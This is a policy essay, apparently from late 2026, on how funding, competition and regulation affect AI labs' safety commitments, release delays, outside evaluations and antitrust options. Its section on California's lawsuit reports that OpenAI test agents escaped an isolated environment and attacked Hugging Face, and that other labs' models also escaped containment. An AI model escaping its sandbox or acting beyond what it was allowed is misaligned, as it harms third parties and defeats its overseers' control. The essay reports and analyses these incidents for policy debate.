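Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, made the training of more powerful models conditional on specific safeguards. Anthropic wrote that this "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the safeguards fell behind. The policy also let Anthropic revise its commitments if other developers refused to match them. On February 24, 2026, the company removed the pause commitment, according to the June 2026 essay *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*. In the new version, Anthropic set nonbinding goals and promised regular risk reports, with outside review in some cases.

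Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that it no longer made sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic's revised policy argues that if a careful company paused alone, developers with weaker protections would set the pace. GovAI, a research institute that studies AI policy, largely accepted this reasoning and noted that Anthropic hadn't lowered any existing safeguard. It also warned that companies that had copied the original policy might also weaken their commitments.

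*The Trillion-Dollar Pause* blames the investors too. Anthropic raised $30 billion at a $380 billion valuation that month, and investors who paid that price expected rapid growth. The essay points out that Anthropic had loosened its policy at each step as its valuation rose. SaferAI, a group that grades companies' risk management, cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 after an earlier revision of the policy in October 2024, and to 1.7 a year later.

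But as a company's models become more capable, its valuation rises and it gives up more by keeping a promise about powerful models. The policy could therefore have loosened as the valuation rose even if no investor had ever mentioned it. Kaplan cited competitors when explaining the change, and no published document shows an investor asking for it. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that, according to reviewers for a safety index, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had, like Anthropic, weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause. Two of these four companies have cloud providers as major shareholders and two belong to rich parent companies, so competition is a better explanation than any one kind of funding.

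### Faster releases and resignations in autumn 2026

Google released Gemini 4 Neon on November 18, 2026, its fourth model in seven weeks. The number of releases is a poor measure of haste, because a company can develop several versions together and release them one by one, so the four launches may share a lot of testing. Google had also published an account of its safety work on one of the four, Gemini 4 Argon, in October, and at first let only selected users try another, Gemini 4 Carbon. The time between the end of training and the launch would be a better measure, but Google hasn't said how long that was.

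Anthropic also felt pressure from a rival that autumn. The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026) reported in September that the company was considering a new release to counter OpenAI's momentum after GPT-6. The report, which cited three people familiar with the plans, came shortly after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for the whole industry to slow down. Anthropic was also preparing to list its shares, so competition and fundraising both gave it reasons to release a model. The report doesn't show that Anthropic shortened any tests.

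Researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic that month, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. By early October, David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left the company and called its culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary. Evan Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic as head of alignment science, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10 percent but judged current models to be low-risk.

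Robinson's account deserves extra weight because he worked on the documents that outsiders rely on. But employees who resign in protest are the most worried, and colleagues who disagree with them rarely make the news. As reported, Coxon and Robinson complained about how the companies behave, not about particular investors.

An earlier resignation had a more direct link to how a lab pays for its products. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported on researchers who left OpenAI and Anthropic in February 2026. The economist Zoë Hitzig, who left OpenAI that month, objected to its decision to show advertisements in ChatGPT. She feared that advertising would give OpenAI a reason to exploit what people tell the chatbot. OpenAI said that advertisements wouldn't affect ChatGPT's answers and that it wouldn't sell users' conversations to advertisers. Hitzig suggested charging businesses more to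 pay for free users, which would be a deliberate cross-subsidy. Her concern was privacy and manipulation, not early releases.

### California's suit against OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of a supposedly isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California sued OpenAI over the attack on November 16. The state claims that OpenAI's practices are a public nuisance and asks a judge to order changes and make the company give up any profits from those practices (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

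The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack the predictable result of a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". It alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days, that OpenAI had missed or ignored earlier signs of escape, and that the company learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. The complaint also says OpenAI admitted to state investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

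OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri told Boone that the suit singled out the company for a problem that every major lab had found. He said OpenAI had since published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards, and created a framework for identifying agents that act against its instructions or goals.

OpenAI can contest these allegations in court. The complaint's introduction blames the company's culture and names no investor, cloud provider or contract. The allegations also concern OpenAI's internal research, where the models didn't yet have the safeguards of a public product. Customers don't see that work, so pressure to hurry it would more likely come from the race to build the next model.

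Other companies' experience supports part of OpenAI's reply. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) recounts that models from Anthropic, Google and Meta also escaped their test environments that summer. Because these companies have very different sources of money, their shared problem is more likely to come from rapidly improving models, weak isolation and competition than from something specific to OpenAI's backers. That doesn't excuse OpenAI if it ignored warnings, and the number of incidents at each company could still depend on how much it spent on security.

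### Models that labs held back

Anthropic finished training the first version of Claude in the summer of 2022 and chose not to release it, saying later that it wanted more safety testing and feared starting a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic released Claude the following March. By waiting, Anthropic probably lost the chance to be first with a popular chatbot. Its money then came largely from investors who cared about AI safety, including Jaan Tallinn and FTX, and it had no large cloud commitment to pay off. The case fits the idea that patient funding makes it easier for a company to be cautious. But Anthropic's founders had strong views about safety before they had any investors, and they chose investors who shared them, so the funding may not explain the delay.

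When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it limited the model to selected organizations because of its hacking ability. By June, about 200 organizations in more than 15 countries had access, according to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*. About two months after the April announcement, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public, with filters that sent some requests to a weaker model.

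Ample funding made this restriction easier for Anthropic. It had raised new money in February, and its revenue kept growing quickly while most customers couldn't use Mythos. Its valuation rose to $965 billion in May. It also had other models to sell, and a lab gives up less by restricting a model that needs a lot of compute when chips are scarce. The restriction also had commercial value, since it showed businesses that Anthropic had an exceptionally capable model and could be trusted with it. Mythos is therefore good evidence that a well-funded lab can hold a model back, but weaker evidence of how much it would sacrifice to do so.

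Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, then played a part in stopping one of its releases. On June 12, 2026, three days after Fable 5 came out, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using it or the restricted Mythos model. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality quickly enough, so it suspended both models worldwide. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* says the ban was triggered by a report of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and that Amazon's chief executive took the report to the White House. Amazon was one of at least six companies that raised concerns with senior officials within a day.

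This is the opposite of what critics usually expect from a funder, because Amazon stood to lose revenue and share value if Anthropic couldn't sell its best model. But Amazon also sells competing models and has customers to protect from hacking, so its motives aren't clear. The danger is also disputed. Security expert Katie Moussouris reviewed an account of the problem and said the model was working as intended. The government kept its evidence secret and had lifted the restrictions by July.

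In the summer of 2026, OpenAI also delayed the wider release of GPT-5.6, first offering it only to trusted partners, because US officials wanted time to assess what it could do, according to *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). Counting every limited release as voluntary caution would therefore give the labs and their funders too much credit.

### Anthropic's delayed training run

Anthropic told investors in its October 2026 IPO prospectus that it had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for a new frontier model by more than a month (Radar Digital, *Anthropic files for IPO and discloses delay in AI training*, 2026). It did this to make the model's weights harder to steal (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month*, 2026). Anthropic also warned in the prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress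 against competitors and hurt its revenue. Investors knew about the delay before the listing, and it didn't prevent the company's largest share sale.

On November 30, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) announced a delay of at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and the model's alignment with its developers' intentions. Public statements don't make clear whether this was the delay in the filing. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay very substantial because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be nearly half of a three-month lead.

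Anthropic could find the money for the delay more easily than the time. If the delay pushed back a major release by six weeks, it might cost up to about $2.5 billion in revenue, based on the same generous method that estimated $1.8 billion for a one-month delay. That would be about 1 percent of the cash Anthropic had after its listing. The cost could be lower, because Anthropic could use the training chips to serve customers in the meantime. Like the earlier estimate, this one leaves out the value of a research lead.

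Amodei also said Anthropic had paused the general release of some new models until it could improve the filters that catch misuse, and had limited employees' use of one model while it continued testing. Limiting employees' use also reduced Anthropic's own gains from the model. Anthropic said it would also try waiting two weeks before using a frontier model to train later ones. Johnson reports that Amodei may extend this wait if safety and security haven't improved enough by January.

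*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from making models more capable to alignment and other safety work. Even at $2 million a year each, these employees would cost about $200 million, or roughly 1 percent of what Anthropic was spending on research and development in early 2026. A poorer lab could pay for a smaller move, but it would have fewer experts to spare.

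Critics doubt that these steps change much. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, calls the essay a step in the right direction but argues that making the risk very small would require many years of slower development and probably an agreement with China. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that Anthropic sometimes gives up money for safety, but says that at other times it doesn't, or outside events force its choice. He also thinks that Anthropic pushes others to race by trying to lead on safety from the front of the race.

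The delay still counts against the strongest causal claim, that cloud funding leaves a lab unable to wait. Anthropic waited even though it had tens of billions of dollars from Amazon and Google, huge compute commitments and a new stock listing. Money alone doesn't explain this, since OpenAI, Google and Meta could also afford a six-week delay. Anthropic's founders have more freedom than most managers because shareholders can't remove them, and departing staff and outside experts had just publicly criticized them over safety.

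### Access for outside evaluators

In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. It has since brought in SecureBio, which studies biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded evaluators, including METR. The evaluators publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

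These arrangements cost little compared with a training run. Their main drawback is the risk that an evaluator will find something embarrassing or that a secret will leak. A rich backer doesn't reduce either risk and might add to them, because a cloud provider's confidential information could be in the same files.

OpenAI's agreements came about a month after Anthropic's, which fits what Amodei calls a "Race to the Top". He says that when Anthropic adopts a good practice, recruits mention it to other employers, who then become more interested in it. But OpenAI also had good reasons to let evaluators in that didn't depend on Anthropic. The White House had endorsed embedded evaluators, as Amodei notes, and OpenAI was under investigation over the Hugging Face attack.

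### Safety ratings

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) is the latest broad comparison of companies' safety practices. A panel of experts graded nine companies on areas such as risk assessment, governance and what they share with the public. The institute campaigns for stricter limits on AI, but it publishes its grading method. The table gives the scores, out of a possible 4.0, reported by eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) and MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East.

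| Rank | Company | Main source of money | Score | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anthropic | Cloud providers, other investors and customers | 2.66 | C+ |
| 2 | OpenAI | Cloud providers, other investors and customers | 2.28 | C |
| 3 | Google DeepMind | Parent company | 2.01 | C |
| 4 | Meta | Parent company | – | Above F |
| 5 and 6 | Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | Parent company; investors and public shareholders | – | Above F |
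| 7 | xAI (now SpaceXAI) | Parent company | 0.65 | F |
| 8 | DeepSeek | Founder's hedge fund | 0.47 | F |
| 9 | Mistral | Outside investors | Below 0.47 | F |

The two labs with the most cloud funding came first and second. If funding type were unrelated to the scores, the chance of this happening among nine labs would be 1 in 36. This makes it hard to argue that cloud money ruins a lab's safety practices. It doesn't show that the money improves them, because safety-minded founders started Anthropic and OpenAI before the cloud providers invested. Which labs count as cloud-funded is also debatable. Alibaba and Tencent both invested in Z.ai, and the pattern is weaker if Z.ai is included.

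Results also varied among Chinese developers. Alibaba and Z.ai both finished ahead of one American and one European company, while DeepSeek finished behind xAI. DeepSeek publishes little about its safety work, and the index's grades can only reflect what companies disclose or tell the institute. Five of the eight companies in the previous edition answered the institute's survey, according to Fortune (2025).

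Changes between editions are slightly more informative than rankings, since a company's founders and country stay the same. Between the winter and summer editions, Meta rose from sixth to fourth without any change in who paid for its lab. xAI fell from fourth to seventh during the same months that it became part of SpaceX, a larger, richer company. One case can't show that a richer parent made xAI less careful, but it is a reminder that a company with more money doesn't automatically spend it on safety.

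The index grades practices, and eWeek cautions that its scores don't certify how safely any model performs. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a different measure in December, which tests whether models refuse harmful requests, including disguised ones, while still answering harmless ones. This is closer to what users experience, but a lab's score doesn't necessarily reflect how long it spent testing. It also doesn't show whether the lab kept its experimental agents isolated or its weights secure.

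### What labs don't publish

No frontier lab publishes yearly figures for safety spending, staff or compute that outsiders could compare across labs. The available figures are OpenAI's promise of 20 percent, an allegation of 1 to 2 percent, and Anthropic's transfer of more than 100 employees to safety work. None of these is a total. Anthropic didn't say how many people already worked on safety, so the transfer could have doubled the group or increased it by a tenth.

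Staff numbers are also becoming a worse measure of safety work. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors that its models increasingly perform its research, including safety research. A lab could then expand its safety work without hiring anyone. But Anthropic also warned that misaligned models could undermine this work and that its ability to measure alignment may decline. More hours of safety research by AI may therefore not make models safer.

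Figures for testing time are also hard to compare. The seven months before GPT-4's release cover everything between training and launch, the single week alleged for GPT-4o covers one evaluation, and the days cited for o3 apply only to some testers. The apparent steep decline therefore comes from figures that measure different things. A fair comparison would use the same start and end points for every model, account for the number of people and chips involved, and include models that a lab tested but never released.

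### Why there is no firm estimate

Even with good data on testing times, the effect of funding would be hard to measure, because funding affects rivals as well as the lab that receives it. Suppose a cloud provider funds Lab A, whose testing then falls from 16 weeks to 10. Over the same period, testing at unfunded Lab B falls from 15 weeks to 11. A researcher might make the usual comparison, subtracting B's four-week drop from A's six-week drop, and conclude that the funding shortened testing by two weeks. But suppose both labs would have cut one week anyway, and B cut the other three to keep up with A. The funding then shortened testing by five weeks at A and three at B, or eight weeks in total, and the usual comparison would miss six of them.

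The comparison can also overstate the deal's effect. Investors prefer labs that are growing quickly, so a lab that already planned to release sooner may attract more money. Its testing would then get shorter after the deal even if the deal didn't cause the change.

There are also too few labs to average out such differences. Perhaps a dozen companies have trained models near the frontier, and almost all of them have rich backers. They face the same rivals, shortages and governments, often at the same time. For instance, DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025 gave every US lab a reason to hurry, regardless of how the lab was funded.

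A sudden loss of funding for reasons unrelated to AI would be a cleaner test of how funding affects safety work and release dates. FTX, a large investor in Anthropic, went bankrupt in November 2022, but Anthropic already had the money. OpenAI also released ChatGPT less than three weeks later, so nobody can separate the effect of losing a backer on Anthropic's plans from the effect of ChatGPT.

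## Rules that would change these incentives

Nobody can yet measure how much a funding deal shortens testing, but regulators still have to decide which deals to allow. Most of the proposed rules come from competition law, which protects customers and the rivals they could switch to. Such a rule can achieve this and still speed up the race, because strengthening rivals helps them catch up with the leading developers.

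### Reviewing minority stakes

Merger review could stop a cloud provider from gaining influence over a lab, or attach conditions to its stake. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority can review deals that give an investor "material influence", meaning the ability to affect a company's policy without controlling it. The company must also have enough UK revenue, or the two firms must together supply at least 25 percent of some product in the UK. The authority normally has four months to act.

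The CMA examined three partnerships and concluded that it couldn't review any of them.

| Partnership | Decision | Influence over the lab | Why there was no review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon and Anthropic | September 2024 | Left undecided | Anthropic's UK revenue and the firms' combined market share were too small |
| Google and Anthropic | November 2024 | No material influence found | A merger case requires influence |
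| Microsoft and OpenAI | March 2025 | High, but short of control | The influence dated from 2019, and Microsoft had not since gained control |

The CMA says in *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) that it didn't investigate in 2019 because AI was at an early stage and OpenAI sold nothing in the UK. By the time the partnership mattered, the deadline for investigating had passed. The CMA added that its decision didn't mean the partnership was free of competition concerns.

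The CMA also learned of some deals late. Google and Anthropic first signed a side letter about Google's rights in October 2022. The CMA discovered those rights in April 2024, while investigating Amazon, according to its *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC*.

Anthropic's UK revenue would probably now be high enough for the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) to review an investment in the company. When the CMA considered Amazon's investment, that revenue was below the £70 million threshold, which has since risen to £100 million. If only 1 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from the UK, its UK revenue for that period would be about £250 million. But the CMA would still have to find that the investor had influence over Anthropic, and Amazon's and Google's shares carry no votes.

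Microsoft, Amazon and Google didn't have to notify US regulators in advance of their investments in OpenAI and Anthropic. Weber and Levesque explain in *Cloud service-AI partnerships* that Microsoft's investment didn't count as control and that OpenAI was exempt as a nonprofit. Amazon and Google lent Anthropic money through convertible notes, which require no filing until they convert. US agencies can still challenge deals that companies didn't have to report. But the latest reported federal inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic concerns risks to consumers, not the labs' ownership, according to Deutscher (2026) in *FTC reportedly investigating OpenAI, Anthropic over potential consumer risks*.

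A stricter rule could require large technology firms to report every sizable stake in a lab. The UK already requires firms it has designated as especially powerful, including Google, to report a stake when it reaches 15 percent. Google's contract with Anthropic caps Google's stake at 14.99 percent.

Competition review of a cloud provider's deal with a lab would slow the race most when the lab needs the money immediately, since a full UK investigation can take most of a year. The conditions regulators attach to a deal could matter more than the delay. If they barred the provider from seeing its partner's research, the provider's own lab would progress more slowly, so the partner would keep its lead for longer and have less reason to rush. But competition regulators wouldn't check whether the partner tests its models properly.

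### Exclusivity and minimum spending

Limits on exclusive contracts would let labs buy compute from more suppliers and sell through more clouds. That would help smaller cloud providers, but it could also speed up a lab that was short of chips. Microsoft and OpenAI had dropped most of their exclusivity by April 2026 without an order from a regulator.

Limits on minimum spending would put a lab under less pressure to release a model to pay its bills. Suppose a lab expects to use compute with a list price of $10 billion, and a supplier charges $8 billion if the lab commits to all of it or $9 billion if it commits to half. A ban on full commitments would cost the lab $1 billion in a normal year, but the lab could cancel half its order if sales collapsed. The supplier would be less certain of demand and might build fewer data centers, which would slow all labs.

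The EU may regulate such terms through its Digital Markets Act, which restricts how the largest platforms, called gatekeepers, treat other businesses. In June, the European Commission took the preliminary view that Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds should count as gatekeepers (*Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services*, 2026). If the Commission confirms this, both firms will have six months to comply. A separate investigation covers bundling and one-sided contract terms, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against corporate concentration, wants the EU to investigate Google's cloud as well.

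The UK has been less concerned about minimum spending. The CMA's inquiry into cloud services, which ended in 2025, found that discounts for committed spending weren't harming competition. *Microsoft set for further crackdown from UK competition watchdog over alleged dominance* (Hale, 2026) reported in October that the regulator might impose special rules on Microsoft's business software. That could affect how Microsoft bundles AI with its office programs, but it wouldn't change how OpenAI pays for compute.

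### Separating clouds from labs

A more drastic rule would bar cloud providers from developing frontier models. In 2023, the legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman proposed separating the layers of the AI industry. There are precedents in other industries. In 1906, for example, Congress barred railroads from carrying most goods they produced themselves, because railroads could favor their own freight over their customers'.

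Separating cloud providers from their own AI labs would remove the providers' reason to favor those labs when chips are scarce. It would also end the practice of selling a model cheaply to attract cloud customers. Independent labs would no longer face that price pressure, but customers would pay more.

The effect on caution is less clear. If Google had to spin off its lab, the lab would lose the support of Google's search profits and have to impress outside investors. Fairer access to chips could also help more labs reach the frontier. Separation remains a proposal. The EU's cloud investigations concern how the firms behave, and the Digital Markets Act allows a breakup only after repeated violations.

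### If clouds couldn't fund the labs they supply

A narrower rule would let cloud providers keep their own labs but stop them from investing in any lab that buys their compute. Its effect would depend on how easily each lab could raise money elsewhere.

| Lab | Money to replace | Likely source | Pressure to release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in late 2026 | $25–35 billion of remaining offers | Savings, public shareholders | Little change |
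| OpenAI in 2026 | $50 billion from Amazon | Investment funds, lenders, a stock listing | Probably higher |
| A young lab, like Anthropic in 2024 | Much of its compute bill | Venture capital, wealthy individuals, governments | Higher, unless it trains smaller models |
| Google's own lab | None | Google | Slightly lower if rivals weaken |

Anthropic might have received better terms, since other investors were offering more than twice what Amazon paid per share in April 2026. But it might have lost priority access to Amazon's chips.

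OpenAI would have had a harder time. If it had replaced Amazon's $50 billion with debt at 9 percent, the rate Anthropic pays on its Broadcom notes, interest would have cost $4.5 billion a year, or about 9 percent of OpenAI's revenue. Debt can also make a lab's owners more willing to gamble on an early release. If OpenAI had instead sold shares to investors who gained nothing from its cloud spending, it would have had to convince them, most obviously with a successful new model.

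The rule would also give cloud providers more to gain from a spending race. Without a stake in the lab, a provider would keep its full margin on each extra dollar of compute, or 40 cents instead of 25 in the earlier example. But it would also lose a shareholder's influence over the lab.

Providers could partly avoid the rule by swapping partners. Amazon could invest in a lab that Microsoft supplies, and Microsoft in one that Amazon supplies. Neither company would get its investment back as revenue, but big technology firms would still own much of the industry. Providers could instead spend the money on their own labs, which might turn weak competitors into serious ones.

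If the rule also applied to existing stakes, Amazon and Google would have to sell 28 percent of Anthropic. At the offering price, those shares were worth at least $280 billion, about three times what the public bought in the listing. Regulators would have to allow years for the sale to avoid a collapse in the share price.

The pressure to release would therefore probably not fall at first, and it would rise at labs that had to find new investors. Training might still slow down, because some labs wouldn't replace all the money. Young labs would lose the most, which would protect the leading companies.

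### Disclosure

A rule could require cloud providers to report how much they invest in each lab and how much revenue they receive from it. Shareholders could then see how much of a provider's growth depends on customers it finances. If shareholders became more skeptical of that growth, providers would have less reason to finance labs, and spending on the race might slow.

Publishing compute prices could raise them. In 1993, Denmark's competition authority began publishing the prices that concrete makers actually charged, hoping to increase competition. Prices rose by 15 to 20 percent within a year, probably because each firm could see when a rival offered a discount and match it. Regulators could avoid this by publishing only yearly totals.

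Rules could also require labs to report their spending on safety. This would have little effect on competition, but it would expose a lab that cut its testing while its training budget grew. Labs would be tempted to count ordinary product work as safety, so auditors would need a narrow measure, such as the chip time spent testing each model before release. That measure would still favor tests that use a lot of chip time over more useful tests that use less.

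Public information is uneven in late 2026. Anthropic had to disclose many of its contracts to list its shares, but OpenAI is still private. California's AI safety law requires large developers to publish their plans for managing severe risks, but not how much they spend on this work.

### Safety terms in compute contracts

A cloud provider could refuse to supply a large training run unless the lab agreed to independent tests and strong security. Lennart Heim and colleagues proposed in 2024 that cloud providers help governments enforce the rules and verify what customers train.

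One provider acting alone would mostly lose customers to the others. If several agreed on the same terms, they could face antitrust trouble. A legal requirement would solve both problems, but it would also give providers with their own models a new way to obstruct competing labs. An independent body should therefore decide whether a lab has met the conditions.

Contracts could also make safety delays cheaper for labs. Anthropic's minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft average about $34 billion a year. If all three let it postpone payments during a six-week delay, it could defer about $3.9 billion. Deferring that amount for a year at 9 percent interest would cost about $350 million. Anthropic doesn't need such a clause now, but a lab short of cash might. The clause should require an outside evaluator to confirm the danger, since a lab with weak sales could otherwise invent a safety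 problem to postpone its bills.

No published contract between a cloud provider and a frontier lab is known to contain such a clause, although many terms are secret. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that cloud providers identify foreign customers and report some of their large training runs. The proposal didn't include safety tests, and President Trump revoked one of the orders behind it a year later.

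### Making funders liable

Lawmakers could change the rule that limits a shareholder's loss to the value of its shares. In 1991, the legal scholars Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman proposed that shareholders pay for harm a company can't cover, in proportion to their stakes.

The lab in the earlier example has $20 billion and could spend $300 million on testing to cut the chance of a $50 billion accident from 2 percent to 1 percent. An investor with 15 percent of the lab would pay $45 million of the cost through its shares and save only $30 million on average, so it would oppose the testing. If shareholders also had to cover the $30 billion the lab couldn't pay after an accident, the investor would owe $4.5 billion of it. Testing would then save the investor another $45 million on average, leaving it $30 million ahead. But if the investor also sold the lab compute and would lose more than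 $30 million in profit because testing caused a delay, it would still oppose the testing.

Because this liability depends on ownership rather than involvement, investors couldn't escape it by avoiding safety decisions. Some would stop investing and the rest would demand higher returns, which would slow the race and hurt young labs most. A rich parent company would have less of an advantage if the rule also stopped it from avoiding liability by putting its lab in a subsidiary with few assets. Collecting from millions of small shareholders would be impractical, so the rule might apply only to owners of, say, 5 percent or more.

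Lawmakers have made little progress on such rules. In 2025, the European Commission withdrew a proposed directive on AI liability. Separate EU rules that apply from December 9, 2026 make software companies liable for defective products even if they weren't careless. Under those rules, a cloud provider can be liable if it sells a lab's model inside its own product, but not if it only owns shares in the lab.

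### Letting labs coordinate

Labs could slow down together, but antitrust law may discourage them. US courts automatically condemn some agreements between competitors, including agreements to fix prices or restrict output. They judge most others by whether the benefits to competition outweigh the harm. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, thinks most joint safety research would pass this test. A joint pause in development is legally riskier because it restricts output.

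Felstead assesses four versions of a pause, which Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023.

| What makes the labs pause | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Each lab decides alone, perhaps under public pressure | Little |
| A contract between labs requires a pause when one of their models fails a safety test | Considerable |
| Each lab has a contract with the same outside auditor, who tells all of them when a model fails | Uncertain, but lower if the tests are objective |
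| A law requires a pause | None |

A US law on joint research already protects some collaborations from being automatically ruled illegal and can spare them triple damages. It excludes agreements that restrict what the partners sell, so Felstead suggests a narrow exception for pauses that are transparent, temporary and open to review. A bill drafted by the Law Reform Institute would exempt labs that exchange information or assistance to reduce the risks of frontier models. The bill clearly covers warnings about a dangerous flaw, but it is less clear whether it covers an agreement to stop training.

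Regulators could act faster than Congress by publishing guidance. In December 2024, the US agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. The old guidelines had a safe zone for partners with at most 20 percent of the market, a limit the leading labs would probably have exceeded. New guidance could reassure labs, but private companies and customers could still sue them.

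The bill was still a draft when Felstead described it, and there is no sign that Congress has since passed an exemption for pauses. Some cooperation is possible without an exemption. In 2025, for example, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models.

Coordination addresses the race more directly than any rule about funding. In Gan's model, labs that choose a common pace are willing to delay for a much smaller reduction in the hazard than a lab acting alone would require. But labs could misuse a pause to keep prices high or to stop a rival from catching up. A time limit and an outside auditor would reduce that danger. A pause among US labs would leave out Chinese developers unless the US and Chinese governments also reached an agreement.

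### More racers or fewer dominant firms

People who fear an AI catastrophe disagree about these proposals with people who fear a few firms controlling the technology, though many people fear both. Opening the market may help new labs reach the frontier, while tolerating concentration may leave fewer labs racing but give them more power.

One argument for tolerating concentration is that high prices are reversible, while a catastrophe may not be. Each extra lab can cause an accident and makes it harder for the others to wait, as in Gan's model. When there are only a few labs, governments can also supervise them more closely, and the labs can more easily agree to pause.

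Supporters of an open market can reply that concentration doesn't reliably produce caution. Two closely matched firms can race as hard as five, and a firm may slow down only once nobody can catch it. By then it might be too powerful for a government to restrain. Independent labs also give worried researchers somewhere else to work and can expose each other's failures.

The argument for concentration works only if the leading lab is far enough ahead to slow down and a government is strong enough to make it do so. Neither condition is clearly met in late 2026. But the argument for openness doesn't justify subsidizing new frontier labs, which would add competitors to the race without necessarily making development more cautious. Regulators could instead encourage competition among businesses that build products on existing models.

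Stronger price competition among businesses that build on AI models could help or hurt the labs that supply them. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) models one AI provider that serves two competing businesses, such as makers of legal assistants. The businesses pay to use the model and to fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own data. If they compete harder on price, more people use their products, so the provider earns more from usage. But the businesses also earn less from better quality, so they buy less fine-tuning.

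Suppose the provider earns $100 million from usage and $40 million from fine-tuning, and lower prices add $15 million of usage. If the businesses halve their fine-tuning, the provider loses $20 million of fine-tuning revenue and perhaps another $5 million because worse products attract fewer users. Its profit falls from $140 million to $130 million. If they cut fine-tuning by only a tenth, these losses are $4 million and $1 million, and its profit rises to $150 million. Qian and colleagues find that the provider loses when the two businesses compete strongly enough on quality, because fine-tuning is then especially valuable to the provider.

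The model has only one provider, so it can't show how labs would race, but it does show that a rule meant to help customers may either increase or reduce the money a lab has for its next AI model. Government subsidies for compute have a more predictable effect, because in this model they always raise the provider's profit. Beijing and Shenzhen offer such subsidies to businesses that use large AI models, so some of that public money probably ends up with the labs.
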